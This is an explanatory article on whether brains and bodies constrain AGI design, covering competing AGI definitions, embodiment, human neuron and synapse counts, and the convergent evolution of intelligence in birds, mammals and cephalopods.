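# Do biological brains and bodies constrain the design of artificial general intelligence?

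## What would it mean for brains and bodies to constrain artificial intelligence?

Every animal that people call intelligent has a brain inside a body that moves. Crows, octopuses and chimpanzees find food, escape predators and solve unfamiliar problems by sensing and acting. The strongest AI systems of 2026 run on processors in data centres. They take in text, images and sound, and they affect the world mainly by writing text and operating software, though in a minority of cases they control robots. AI research, neuroscience and philosophy all bear on whether the biology of brains and bodies limits how engineers can build such systems. Much of the disagreement arises because authors use the terms "general intelligence" and "constrain" in different senses.

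The meaning of "embodiment" is more settled. *Towards general embodied intelligence* (2026) applies the word to an agent with a physical body that allows both sensing and motor control. It classes large language models (neural networks trained on huge quantities of text to predict the next word) as disembodied, because they learn from fixed collections of data and cannot touch anything. The distinction is a little blurry, because a language model that runs a program, reads the error message and tries again is getting feedback from its own actions, even though it has no physical body.

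### What counts as general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Authors disagree on whether the definition should also include physical tasks, and whether biological bodies constrain the design of AGI depends heavily on that choice.

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" included a biological constraint. Mark Gubrud, writing about military technology in 1997, used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed" and can do work in an operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Read literally, this definition excludes any machine simpler than a brain, whatever it can do. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed nine definitions, including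 Gubrud's, and concluded that a good one should consider what a system can do and ignore the mechanism. Their "Competent AGI" performs at or above the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. They count only non-physical tasks because they think physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for AGI.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of how researchers define AGI, calls that restriction unexplained, since a physical task is no harder to specify and score than a mental one. It argues that ranking the mental above the physical is a value judgement. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, do offer a reason. They define AGI as matching the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its motors and sensors. This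 works well for a weak motor or a crude fingertip sensor. It works less well for the control of movement, which is a computing problem and one that brains spend a good deal of effort on. (Their own test battery keeps a trace of the body: it includes reaction times and the speed and accuracy of moving a pointer such as a virtual mouse.)

Google DeepMind's newer framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), splits cognition into ten faculties and proposes comparing a system with a sample of adults on each. One faculty, "generation", covers producing speech, text and computer actions, and also motor movements. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a serious weakness in any faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

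Other definitions clearly require a body. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, proposed a test in which a machine walks into an average American home and makes coffee, and the psychologist Gary Marcus proposed a similar test of cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. *Physical AI* (2026) uses the term "Physical AGI" for a system that combines broad understanding with reliable action in the physical world, and can solve unfamiliar problems there about as well as capable people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to any definition based on "cognitive tasks", arguing that a system that cannot do things like locomotion is not general. OpenAI's charter, which refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", is ambiguous about whether a body is needed, because a great deal of paid work is physical. Morris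 and colleagues infer that OpenAI did not mean to include robots because it closed its robotics division in 2021, but that is fairly weak evidence of what the company meant in 2018, when it wrote the charter.

If a test for artificial general intelligence includes making coffee, the system needs some kind of body to pass it. This is true by definition and tells an engineer little. It does not follow that the system must learn through a body, that the body must resemble an animal's, or that the computer must sit inside it. If the test includes only cognitive tasks, it is an empirical question whether a system can become competent at them without ever having had a body. Morris and colleagues do not require a robot in their definition, but they allow that physical experience may turn out to be necessary for the world knowledge behind some cognitive tasks.

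### Three strengths of constraint

"Constrain" can mean that no system could be generally intelligent without a given feature of brains or bodies. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) hypothesizes that embodiment is necessary in this sense, though perhaps not sufficient. One reason it gives is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. This is a weak argument for necessity, because evolution could not have produced an animal without a body, so these agents would have bodies whether or not intelligence requires them. The paper also suggests that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind. Unless the two kinds differ on some task, a definition based on capabilities cannot distinguish them, and no bodiless system could count as a counterexample, because its intelligence could always be called simulated.

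Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that intelligence strictly requires grounding, the connection that makes symbols or internal states about things outside the system. On their account, a body, physical or virtual, is sufficient because it supplies grounding, but other routes may supply it too. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) finds convergent evidence that people's concepts rest on sensing and moving, but concludes that this evidence does not show that general intelligence is impossible in a disembodied system.

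In a weaker sense, a feature of brains or bodies constrains AI if it offers a practical advantage, meaning that it is the cheapest or fastest route to general intelligence but not the only one. Several of the neuroscientists interviewed for the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026) talk in these terms. Matthew Whiteway of Columbia University expects that placing neural networks in robots could greatly improve their understanding of how the senses fit together, and notes that people need far less data than AI does to learn a language. Juan Alvaro Gallego of Imperial College London partly thinks a body is crucial for human-like general intelligence, but can also imagine that goals and something to interact with in a realistic digital world would be enough. Whether a feature offers a practical advantage can change as the prices of data, computing and robots change.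 A single success without the feature would show that it isn't strictly required, but the feature could still offer a practical advantage if that success was expensive.

A biological feature may also have no bearing on AI design. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo argues this for the human brain's complexity, mysteriousness and efficiency. Evolution tends to produce designs with these properties even where a simple, wasteful design would serve human purposes nearly as well or better, so they are almost no evidence that transformative AI will be hard to build. But he treats some biological quantities as informative, and the same essay offers weak evidence that the human brain and the human lifetime make a reasonable anchor for forecasts.

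### Feathers and aircraft

A pigeon needs its flight feathers to fly, but an airliner flies without any. Even machines that flap their wings normally use membranes. *A flapping feathered wing-powered aerial vehicle* (2021) describes one whose wings were covered with real bird feathers. It took off, flew for up to 63.88 seconds and landed safely. Feathers can therefore work on a machine, but engineers have other ways to make a light surface that pushes on air.

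Fixed-wing aircraft still use a bird's curved wing section, which helps to generate lift and which *Biological Engineering* (2025) traces back to Leonardo da Vinci's 1505 notes on bird flight. Flapping is an intermediate case. Airliners don't flap, but fixed-wing aircraft remain poor at hovering and manoeuvring, and the same paper credits small flapping machines with superior precision and energy efficiency. The only strict requirement for winged flight is that the wing pushes air downwards, which comes from the physics of air more than from the biology of birds.

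Which features matter also depends on the goal. *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a call for closer ties between neuroscience and AI, points out that aeronautical engineers never aimed at "bird-level" flight. Had they wanted a machine that could fly through dense forest and settle gently on a branch, they would have had to study birds much more closely, and AI researchers do aim at human-level intelligence. George (2019), in *What can the brain teach us about building artificial intelligence?*, adds that the idea of flight without flapping itself came from watching eagles soar, and warns that a researcher who ignores birds and merely optimises some measure of flight may end up with a catapult. Both replies are fair, and both lean on the definition of AGI. Someone who wants the equivalent of landing on a branch has more to learn from animals than someone who wants theorems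 and software. (The roboticist Hans Moravec used flight for another purpose, to argue that intelligence in animals shows it to be within reach of engineers.)

### The features at issue

"The brain" and "the body" are too coarse as units because each has several features that could separately constrain artificial intelligence. A brain's size includes both its volume and its number of parts. Energy use is a separate feature, since a small machine could use more energy than a large one. Wiring means which cells connect to which, and in what layout. The question about material is whether living cells do something that silicon cannot. The body's senses and limbs are also separate features, since a camera on a wall can see without moving and a blindfolded person can move without seeing.

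The last feature is the brain's location, which people tend to overlook because it never varies in vertebrates. The brain is in the head, so its signals travel at most the length of the body, but a robot's main computer can be in another building. Burnell and colleagues note that a system's response speed depends partly on its hardware and network as well as its thinking, and they give the self-driving car as an example where a correct answer is useless if it comes late.

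A researcher can hold a different view on each of these. For example, one could consistently think that a system must have some sensory contact with the world, that hands would speed up its learning, and that living tissue is irrelevant.

### The human brain in figures

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends out electrical pulses. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another. Most size comparisons between brains and machines start from counts of neurons and synapses, and both counts are less certain than their wide use suggests.

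The brain's mass, volume and power consumption are reasonably well established. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives an average mass of 1,400 grams, a volume of about 1,350 cubic centimetres and a power of 15 to 25 watts. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* uses lower values of 1,200 cubic centimetres and about 15 watts. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* puts consumption at roughly 400 kilocalories a day, or a little under 20 watts. This is tiny compared with a data centre's consumption but large for an animal. According to *Synapses*, a review of the brain's energy demands, the brain makes up 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's oxygen at rest.

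*Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) shows how little evidence supports the usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain. The figure comes from a 2009 study of four brains, all from men aged 50 to 71. The four counts averaged 86.1 billion, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion. With four brains, the 95% margin of error on the mean is 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or about 13 billion, so the data support an average between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study that Goriely found used the same counting technique on five women aged 71 to 84, and gives an average between 61 and 73 billion. Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. The two groups differed in sex, age and brain weight, and the laboratories may have made different systematic errors.

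Of the five women's brains, the lightest, at 1,014 grams, held about 72 billion neurons, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, about 63 billion. Five brains are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that brain weight is not a reliable guide to a person's neuron count. Counts for the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, are even less certain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives 16 billion as the usual figure and cites three studies whose averages range from 10 to 21 billion.

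The number of synapses has only been estimated, never counted. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* cites about 100 trillion dendritic spines, the small protrusions on which many synapses sit, in the human cortex. Multiplying synapse density by cortical volume gives a higher total. *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre throughout the cortex, and at that density 100 trillion synapses would fill about 150 cubic centimetres, which is less than the volume of the cortex. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies the number of neurons by the average number of synapses on each, then halves the product because every synapse belongs to two neurons. Goriely's range for the number of neurons makes that result uncertain by a factor of 1.6, before any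 error in the synapses per neuron. Together, these estimates support little more precision than "somewhere above 100 trillion".

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units. Each unit typically multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, applies a fixed rule to the total and passes the output to other units. The numbers that training adjusts, mostly these weights, are called parameters. Since a weight sets how strongly one unit affects another, people often compare a network's parameter count with the brain's synapse count. The comparison is loose because a weight is a single number, whereas synapses differ in structure and behaviour even along one branch of one neuron. The science historian Matthew Cobb goes further, telling Quanta Magazine (2025) that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all". In *What is artificial general intelligence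 (AGI)?*, Bergmann and Downie (2024) suggest that copying the brain's structure may not be necessary, since many of the most capable networks do not strictly follow it.

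## How often have capable brains evolved, and how different are they?

Chimpanzees, elephants, dolphins, crows, parrots and octopuses can all solve unfamiliar problems. Their last common ancestor was probably a small worm-like animal, so at least some of them must have evolved this ability separately. How many did so depends on what one counts. The wings of bats and birds are *homologous* as forelimbs, meaning that both animals inherited the limb from a common ancestor, but they are *convergent* as wings, meaning that they evolved separately, because that ancestor could not fly. The same difficulty arises when comparing brains, at several levels from cell types to behaviour.

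| Lineage | Last ancestor shared with humans | Layout of the brain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apes and monkeys | About 7 million years ago for chimpanzees, about 40 million for capuchin monkeys | Layered cortex |
| Elephants, whales and dolphins | Roughly 90 to 100 million years ago | Layered cortex, with one of the usual six layers faint or missing |
| Crows and parrots | Roughly 320 million years ago | Clusters of cells in the pallium, without cortical layers |
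| Octopuses and cuttlefish | More than 500 million years ago | Lobes in a ring around the gullet; in octopuses, most neurons are in the arms |

### Elephants and dolphins

Primates, elephants and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) all inherited a neocortex, the six-layered sheet that makes up most of the mammalian cortex, but they evolved large brains separately and much later. The neocortex also changed. In most mammals, layer 4 receives most of the sensory signals from the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Cetaceans have little or no layer 4, and anatomists have not found a clear one in elephants. So even among mammals, complex behaviour does not seem to depend on the usual six layers.

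Plotnik, Lair and colleagues (2011), in *Elephants know when they need a helping trunk in a cooperative task*, tested Asian elephants in pairs. Each pair had to pull both ends of one rope at the same time to bring food within reach, and if one elephant pulled alone, the rope slid out. When the researchers delayed the partner's arrival, the elephants held off pulling for up to 45 seconds. They also mostly refrained when the partner was present but could not reach its end of the rope. A simple learned rule, such as "pull when another elephant is standing there", would explain the waiting but not this second result. One young elephant found an easier solution and stood on her end of the rope while her partner pulled.

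In the best-known dolphin experiment, described in *Comprehension of sentences by bottlenosed dolphins*, Herman, Richards and Wolz (1984) taught one dolphin an artificial language of gestures and another a language of computer-generated sounds. Word order mattered in both languages, so taking a hoop to a ball and taking a ball to a hoop were different commands. Both dolphins carried out many commands they had never received before, well above chance. Schusterman and Gisiner (1988) obtained similar results with sea lions, but argued that the animals had learned which signs stood for objects and which for actions, plus a few rules about order, and that calling the commands "sentences" added nothing. This is a fair objection to the linguistic interpretation, but an animal that applies learned rules to new combinations is still behaving fairly flexibly.

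These studies are small, as most studies of elephants and dolphins have to be. They provide much stronger evidence that the animals behave flexibly than for any explanation of how they do it.

### Crows and parrots

The pallium is the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain, and in birds it consists of large clusters of neurons with no obvious layers. Around 1900, anatomists thought that brains had evolved in successive stages, with the neocortex added last. They assumed that higher cognition needed a cortex, and concluded that birds were incapable of it. *Cognition without Cortex* (Güntürkün and Bugnyar, 2016) reviewed the evidence against that conclusion and argued that parrots and corvids (crows and their relatives) match apes in both the level and the range of their cognitive abilities.

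Their comparison covers several standard tests. In one, an animal holds a piece of food and can swap it for better food, or more of the same food, if it waits. Crows and ravens waited up to three to six minutes for better food, but at most about 20 seconds for more of the same food. Capuchin monkeys waited up to 40 seconds for better food and usually no more than 20 for extra food, while macaques and chimpanzees waited three to four minutes even for extra food. In another test, the animal must follow an object that moves while hidden from view. Most of the corvids and parrots tested can do this, as can apes. The birds also failed some tasks. Carrion crows lost track of food when the experimenter swapped the positions of the containers. Large-billed crows could judge how well they had done on a memory test but not how well they were about to do, whereas rhesus and capuchin monkeys can predict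 how well they will do. "On par with apes" is a reasonable summary of these mixed results, as long as it isn't taken to mean that the two kinds of mind are the same.

Güntürkün and Bugnyar discuss two criticisms of this research. The first is that the best results came from food hoarding, for which corvids might have a narrow, built-in talent. Western scrub jays remember what they hid, where and when, and they move their food if another bird was watching. A species that relies on hidden food could have evolved those skills without becoming more intelligent in general. Güntürkün and Bugnyar reply that corvids also do well in tests unrelated to hoarding, and that they form alliances, intervene in other birds' disputes and console the losers. The second criticism is that Alex, an African grey parrot who could label objects and report whether two of them were the same or different, might have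 been responding to unintended cues from his trainers. Later experiments used larger samples of parrots and corvids, tested some of them on touchscreens with no experimenter to give cues, and still found signs of reasoning.

*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) addresses the hoarding objection by testing ravens on tool use and trading. Wild ravens do not regularly use tools, and they do not trade. The researchers taught five captive ravens to open a puzzle box with a stone tool and, separately, to exchange a token for food. They then showed the birds the box without the tool and took the box away. Later they offered a tray that held the tool among useless objects, and some time after that they brought back the box. The ravens usually chose the right object and kept it, even when the box or the trading partner would not return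 for 17 hours. They also tended to choose the tool over a small treat on the tray.

A raven could do all this without thinking about the future. The tool and the token had both led to excellent food during training, so a bird that grabs the object with the best history of reward would look like a planner. Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf (2017) raised this objection in *Flexible Planning in Ravens?*, and Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested it in a simulation. His program learned only by association. Objects that had led to reward gained value themselves, and the program became more likely to take actions that led to valued objects. The simulation reproduced the main patterns in the raven data.

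Some evidence supports Kabadayi and Osvath. Their ravens were more willing to give up an immediate treat when they could use the tool soon than when they had to wait, so the birds were not attaching a single fixed value to it. A better test would use a useful object with no history of reward. Lind's program reproduced both the raven results and those of an earlier experiment in which apes saved tools for later. If association explains the ravens' behavior, it may well explain the apes' too, so the simulation does not put ravens below apes. The raven experiment still works as a reply to people who think that birds have only a hoarding instinct.

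### Octopuses and cuttlefish

An octopus has no pallium. Its central brain is a set of lobes that encircles the gullet, and larger optic lobes sit behind the eyes. Most of its neurons are in its arms.

Octopuses are famous for their escapes. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* lists animals that leave their tanks, unscrew jar lids and carry shells about as shields. Such stories are hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many failed attempts came first or what else the animal might have been doing. Schnell, Amodio and colleagues (2021) complain in *How intelligent is a cephalopod?* that many claims of causal reasoning or planning in this group rest largely on anecdotes. (Cephalopods are the group that contains octopuses, cuttlefish and squid.)

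There are a few controlled experiments. Richter, Hochner and Kuba (2016), in *Pull or push?*, trained seven common octopuses to take food from an L-shaped container. They then put the container behind a transparent partition, so that the octopus had to bring it through a tight hole by pulling, releasing and pushing. Once an animal had mastered this, the researchers changed the container's starting position, made the partition opaque, or varied the position at random. All seven learned every version, slowing down at each change and then recovering quickly. Quick trial and error would produce the same pattern, and Richter and colleagues claim only that octopuses adapt flexibly, which seems right.

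Cuttlefish have passed a self-control test similar to those used on crows and monkeys. In *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task*, Schnell and colleagues (2021) let six cuttlefish choose between a less preferred food available at once and live shrimp behind a door that opened later. The animals waited between 50 and 130 seconds for the shrimp, but did not wait when the door was never going to open. Capuchin monkeys wait for roughly similar times, but the tasks differ too much to rank the species. Cuttlefish also spend much of their lives motionless and camouflaged, so they may find waiting easy for reasons that have little to do with self-control.

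The evidence for octopuses and cuttlefish is thinner than for corvids, particularly on planning and reasoning. It does show that they learn and adjust their behavior well beyond fixed reflexes, even though their brains have almost nothing in common with a mammal's above the level of the neuron.

### Did birds and mammals inherit the same circuit?

Birds are the hard case, because their brains do resemble those of mammals apart from the layers. In both groups, sensory signals pass through a chain of three kinds of neuron in the pallium. Input neurons receive signals from the thalamus and pass them to integrator neurons, which combine signals from several sources. Output neurons then send the result from the pallium to the rest of the brain. These neurons occupy different layers of the neocortex in mammals and separate clusters in birds. Birds have one such chain in the hyperpallium, at the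 top of the forebrain, and another in the dorsal ventricular ridge (DVR), a large mass of cells beneath it.

Harvey Karten, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began tracing these connections in pigeons and other birds in the 1960s. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the neurons of this circuit from a common ancestor, and that the neurons later became arranged in layers in the mammalian lineage. Decades later, Luis Puelles of the University of Murcia compared embryos and argued that the neocortex and the DVR must have evolved separately, because they grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium. According to Quanta Magazine, one camp compared adult circuits and the other compared embryos for years, without much effort to settle the disagreement.

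Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 applied newer methods to the dispute. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules in individual cells. Because a cell makes RNA from the genes it is using, the counts give a profile of what the cell is doing. Software groups cells with similar profiles into types, which researchers can compare across species. Two cells may have similar profiles because they share an ancestor or because they do the same job, and tracking cells through development helps to separate these explanations. Dividing cells build a chemical label called EdU into their DNA, so injecting it into an embryo marks the neurons that form at about that time. Researchers can later find those neurons and see what they became.

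Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, used both methods on chicks and mice, and also labelled neurons in geckos. (Amniotes are reptiles, birds and mammals.) In a mouse's neocortex, output neurons form first, then input neurons, then integrators. In a chick's DVR, input neurons form first, and in the part that handles vision, the last neurons to form are not part of the circuit. In the chick's hyperpallium, most neurons formed in a burst during the middle and later stages, and when a neuron formed did not predict its role. The hyperpallium was more likely than the DVR to match the neocortex, because it grows from the same region of the embryo.

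In geckos, the DVR develops in the same order as in chicks, but the dorsal cortex, a small layered region, seems to produce output neurons first, as the neocortex does. Mammals and geckos may therefore have kept an old sequence that birds lost. The gecko result is only tentative because it comes from eight embryos, too few for statistical tests. If it holds up, the case for separate origins is stronger for the DVR than for the pallium's sensory circuits as a whole.

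Gene activity differed more between chicks and mice in excitatory neurons than in inhibitory ones. Excitatory neurons make the cells they signal to more likely to fire, and they carry the three-step circuit. Inhibitory neurons make other cells less likely to fire. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues pooled early-forming neurons from both species and used software to group them by gene activity. In four of the six excitatory groups, more than 85% of the cells came from one species. None of the four inhibitory groups was so one-sided.

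Zaremba, Fallahshahroudi and colleagues surveyed the chicken's pallium much more broadly in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (2024 preprint; published in *Science* in February 2025). They profiled 91,829 cells from adults and 142,429 from embryos at eight stages, and compared the adult types with those of mice and lizards. Nearly all the chicken's inhibitory types had a clear counterpart in the mouse. Several excitatory types in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, also had one, as did one type typical of the claustrum, a thin sheet of cells beneath the mammalian cortex. These types seem to have been inherited from the common ancestor of birds and mammals, although some are now found in different places in the two animals. For example, one inhibitory type that belongs to a small part of the amygdala in mice is found throughout the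 chicken's pallium.

The excitatory neurons of the hyperpallium and of the nidopallium, which makes up most of the DVR, matched mammalian cells poorly. The DVR's input neurons are especially hard to reconcile with Karten's theory. If he was right, they should resemble the neurons in layer 4 of the neocortex, which do the same job. Zaremba and colleagues found that the DVR's input neurons most resemble neurons in the mouse's piriform cortex, which processes smell.

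Hecker, Kempynck and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, compared enhancers, which are stretches of DNA that help to determine which genes a cell switches on. They trained neural networks to recognise the patterns in each cell type's enhancers and then measured how far the patterns matched across species. Inhibitory neurons again matched closely, and excitatory neurons matched to varying degrees. Excitatory neurons in the mesopallium, another part of the bird's DVR, best matched neurons in the deep layers of the mammalian cortex.

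All three papers report that last resemblance, but how to interpret it is unresolved. The 2024 preprint called it homology, while the version in *Science* says only that the gene profiles are "akin". That caution seems justified, because some of the matching neurons in mice send signals to the thalamus, while neurons in the mesopallium mostly connect to other parts of the forebrain. The papers are also a little less independent than they look, because Fernando García-Moreno of the Achucarro Basque Center for Neuroscience was a senior author on two of them. The third, by Hecker and colleagues, came from a different team and used a different method.

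### How strong is the case against a shared origin?

Rueda-Alaña and colleagues count two circuits as homologous only if they also develop in the same way, including coming from the same part of the embryo and forming their neurons in the same order. Much of the disagreement is about this rule. Someone who thinks that cells with matching profiles are homologous wherever they formed will draw different conclusions from the same data. Development can also drift while the resulting circuit stays the same. A common ancestor might have had the three-step circuit, and its descendants might have kept it because it was useful, even as the way their embryos built it changed. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues admit that their methods cannot exclude this.

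They give several reasons for thinking it unlikely. The same labelling technique shows that the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, forms in nearly the same order across amniotes, so circuits known to be inherited can keep their order of assembly. They know of no other circuit regarded as homologous whose development differs this much. Nobody has described the three-step circuit in amphibians, and later work failed to confirm an early report of it in fish. The cerebellum alone does not show that every inherited circuit must keep its order of assembly, but together these points shift the burden of proof onto people who believe in a shared origin.

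*Development and Evolution of Pallial Cell Types and Structures in Amniotes*, a doctoral thesis (Zaremba, 2025), describes earlier evidence for the same conclusion. Neurons from the reptilian DVR look like neocortical neurons when researchers compare all active genes, but more like cells from the amygdala and the piriform cortex when they compare only transcription factors, the proteins that switch other genes on and off. Many biologists think that transcription factors are better evidence of a cell's ancestry, while the other genes reflect its current function. If so, DVR and neocortical neurons have different ancestries but have come to do similar work, as convergence would produce.

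In chickens, convergence occurs even within a single brain. The hyperpallium and the nidopallium begin in different parts of the embryo and still contain mostly different cells shortly before hatching, but in adults they share several types of excitatory neuron. It is therefore hard to predict what a bird's neuron will do from where it originated, or to infer its origin from its adult profile.

Some researchers still support a broader form of the older view. *The neural bases of vertebrate motor behaviour through the lens of evolution* traces the neocortex's basic connections, its maps of sensation and movement, and its functions back to the earliest vertebrates. If that is right, birds and mammals started with much of their wiring in common. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints*, a study of turtles and geckos,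 infers that the last common ancestor of amniotes probably already had all the main subdivisions of the pallium. But *Evolution of Pallial Areas and Networks Involved in Sociality* notes that the same embryonic compartments have developed into very different adult regions in mammals than in reptiles and birds.

Researchers disagree about whether Puelles or Karten was right. Maria Tosches of Columbia University, who studies the development of vertebrate brains, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was. Güntürkün thought the results were closer to Karten's ideas, and García-Moreno said that both had been right. Zaremba's summary is mixed. Her results mostly contradict the circuit-based theory and fit the embryo-based theory better, but they do not support a neat one-to-one match between regions. On balance, the evidence now favours separate origins for the excitatory part of the circuit in the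 DVR of birds and the neocortex of mammals.

None of this evidence is directly about intelligence. The laboratory animals were chickens, mice, geckos and other lizards, which are not known for planning ahead, and Rueda-Alaña and colleagues studied circuits that process the senses. None of these papers includes a comparable atlas for a raven or a chimpanzee. It is reasonable to infer from the cell biology and the behavioural experiments together that intelligence evolved at least twice, but the sequencing data alone do not establish it.

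### How independent are the cases?

The number of independent cases depends on the level of description, because each pair of lineages has some features in common and not others. Every animal in the table inherited neurons, electrical pulses and synapses. Octopuses share little else with the rest. Birds and mammals also share the pallium as a region, the subpallium beneath it, the inhibitory neurons, and parts of the hippocampus. Güntürkün and Bugnyar trace the basic circuits of the subpallium back more than 500 million years. Primates, elephants and dolphins share the neocortex as well, so their brains are three enlargements of one design. Parrots and corvids are fairly close relatives within the birds, and it is unclear how capable their common ancestor was.

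Some of the abilities may be inherited too. Chickens, pigeons and rodents all show a form of memory for what happened, where and when. Güntürkün and Bugnyar suggest that birds and mammals may have inherited basic skills from their common ancestor, and that corvids, parrots and primates later evolved more complex ones. They infer that the complex skills arose separately, because no one has reported skills of comparable scope in reptiles. This inference is sensible, but it relies on an absence of evidence, and better tests of lizards and turtles could weaken it.

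By a conservative count, flexible problem-solving has evolved separately from much simpler nervous systems three times, in mammals, birds and cephalopods. Cephalopods are the most independent case, but the behavioural evidence for them is the weakest. The behavioural evidence is strong for birds, although their case is only partly independent.

If birds and mammals did reach the three-step circuit separately, one explanation for the resemblance is that few designs work. Tosches told Quanta Magazine that there are "limited degrees of freedom" for building an intelligent brain, at least within vertebrates. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues similarly speculate that this arrangement is efficient. They also simulated the growth of both circuits as random networks, adding neurons in the order seen in mice or in chicks, and found that similar spontaneous activity could emerge from either. The simulation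 is only weak support, because real circuits are not wired at random and the activity matched only when the connection strengths were set to suitable values.

Shared starting materials could also explain the resemblance. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, a co-author of the chick and mouse study, compared its result with the wings of birds and bats. Both kinds of wing evolved from inherited arms, but a dragonfly's wing contains no arm at all. Birds and mammals likewise began with the same inhibitory neurons and the same thalamus sending signals to the same general region. They may therefore have ended up with similar circuits even if many quite different designs would work.

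Octopuses are the natural test of these explanations because they began with none of that machinery. Bradley Colquitt of the University of California, Santa Cruz, suggested to Quanta Magazine that learning how octopuses evolved intelligence could reveal which constraints apply to all animals, not just vertebrates. Octopus anatomy is already evidence against the idea that only a few layouts work, because a ring of lobes and eight arms rich in neurons are nothing like a pallium. If octopus circuits had the same division into input, integrator and output neurons, that would be much better evidence for a general rule than any further similarity between a chicken and a mouse.

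## How small can a capable brain be?

Ravens and chimpanzees perform equally well on one test of self-control, although a chimpanzee's brain has more than 25 times the volume of a raven's. In the test, described in *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016), an animal learns to take food from the middle of an opaque tube by reaching in at one end. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal must still reach in at the end instead of grabbing at the food through the wall. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues ran this test on ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws in 2016 and combined their results with earlier data on seven other bird species. Jackdaws outranked capuchin monkeys, whose brains are more than 12 times as large. Among the birds, species with larger brains did better.

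Brain size therefore predicted performance among the birds, but not between birds and primates. Chappell warns against reading too much into a single task. Four of the other bird species improved over the trials, so familiarity with transparent objects may matter as well as self-control. Still, a 25-fold gap is hard to explain if volume is a good measure of what a brain can do.

### Counting neurons

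Volume is a poor measure partly because neurons differ in size. Most modern comparisons rely on neuron counts from the isotropic fractionator, a method Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent introduced in 2005. The researcher dissolves a piece of preserved brain in detergent, which breaks the cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. Stirring spreads the nuclei evenly through the liquid, so a count from a few drops gives the total. An antibody that sticks to the nuclei of neurons then shows what fraction of the cells were neurons. The method destroys the tissue, so it doesn't show how the neurons were connected.

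Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, used such counts from 41 species to work out how the mass of a brain region grows as it gains neurons. The mass of the cerebral cortex rises with the number of neurons to the power of 1.69 in the non-primates sampled, which include rodents, shrews and antelopes, but only to the power of 1.09 in primates. A cortex with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 49 times as heavy in a non-primate and about 12 times as heavy in a primate. The other cells in the brain keep much the same density in every species, so Herculano-Houzel and colleagues attribute the difference to the neurons, which get much larger in bigger non-primate brains and only slightly larger in bigger primate ones.

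The difference is small in small animals and enormous in large ones. The smoky shrew has 9.8 million neurons in a cortex of 0.1 grams. If its cortex grew by the non-primate rule until it had the human cortex's 16 billion neurons, it would weigh roughly 27 kilograms. The human cortex weighs 1.2. (The extrapolation starts from one tiny, rounded mass, so only its order of magnitude means much.)

Signals also cross a compact brain faster because they have less far to travel. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in cortical neurons nearly triples the time a signal takes to cross a rodent's cortex but increases it by less than half in a primate's. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* (Ventura-Antunes, Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2013) reports that a primate cortex also has less white matter, the tissue made up of long connecting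 fibres, than a rodent cortex with a similar number of neurons.

Birds pack their neurons even more tightly. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain*, Olkowicz, Kocourek and colleagues (2016) used the same technique on parrots and songbirds, the group that includes crows and ravens. These birds had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Chappell suggests that flight favoured light brains with small neurons.

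In *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022) later extended the counts to 251 species, including 107 species of lizards, snakes and turtles whose neurons they counted themselves. A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million neurons in its brain, while a goldcrest, a 4.5-gram songbird, has 164 million. On average, birds and mammals have about 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same body mass. The statistical analysis showed only four major changes in the relation between neuron number and body mass in more than 300 million years. They came with the first birds, the first mammals, the primates, and a group of land birds that includes parrots, songbirds, owls and hawks.

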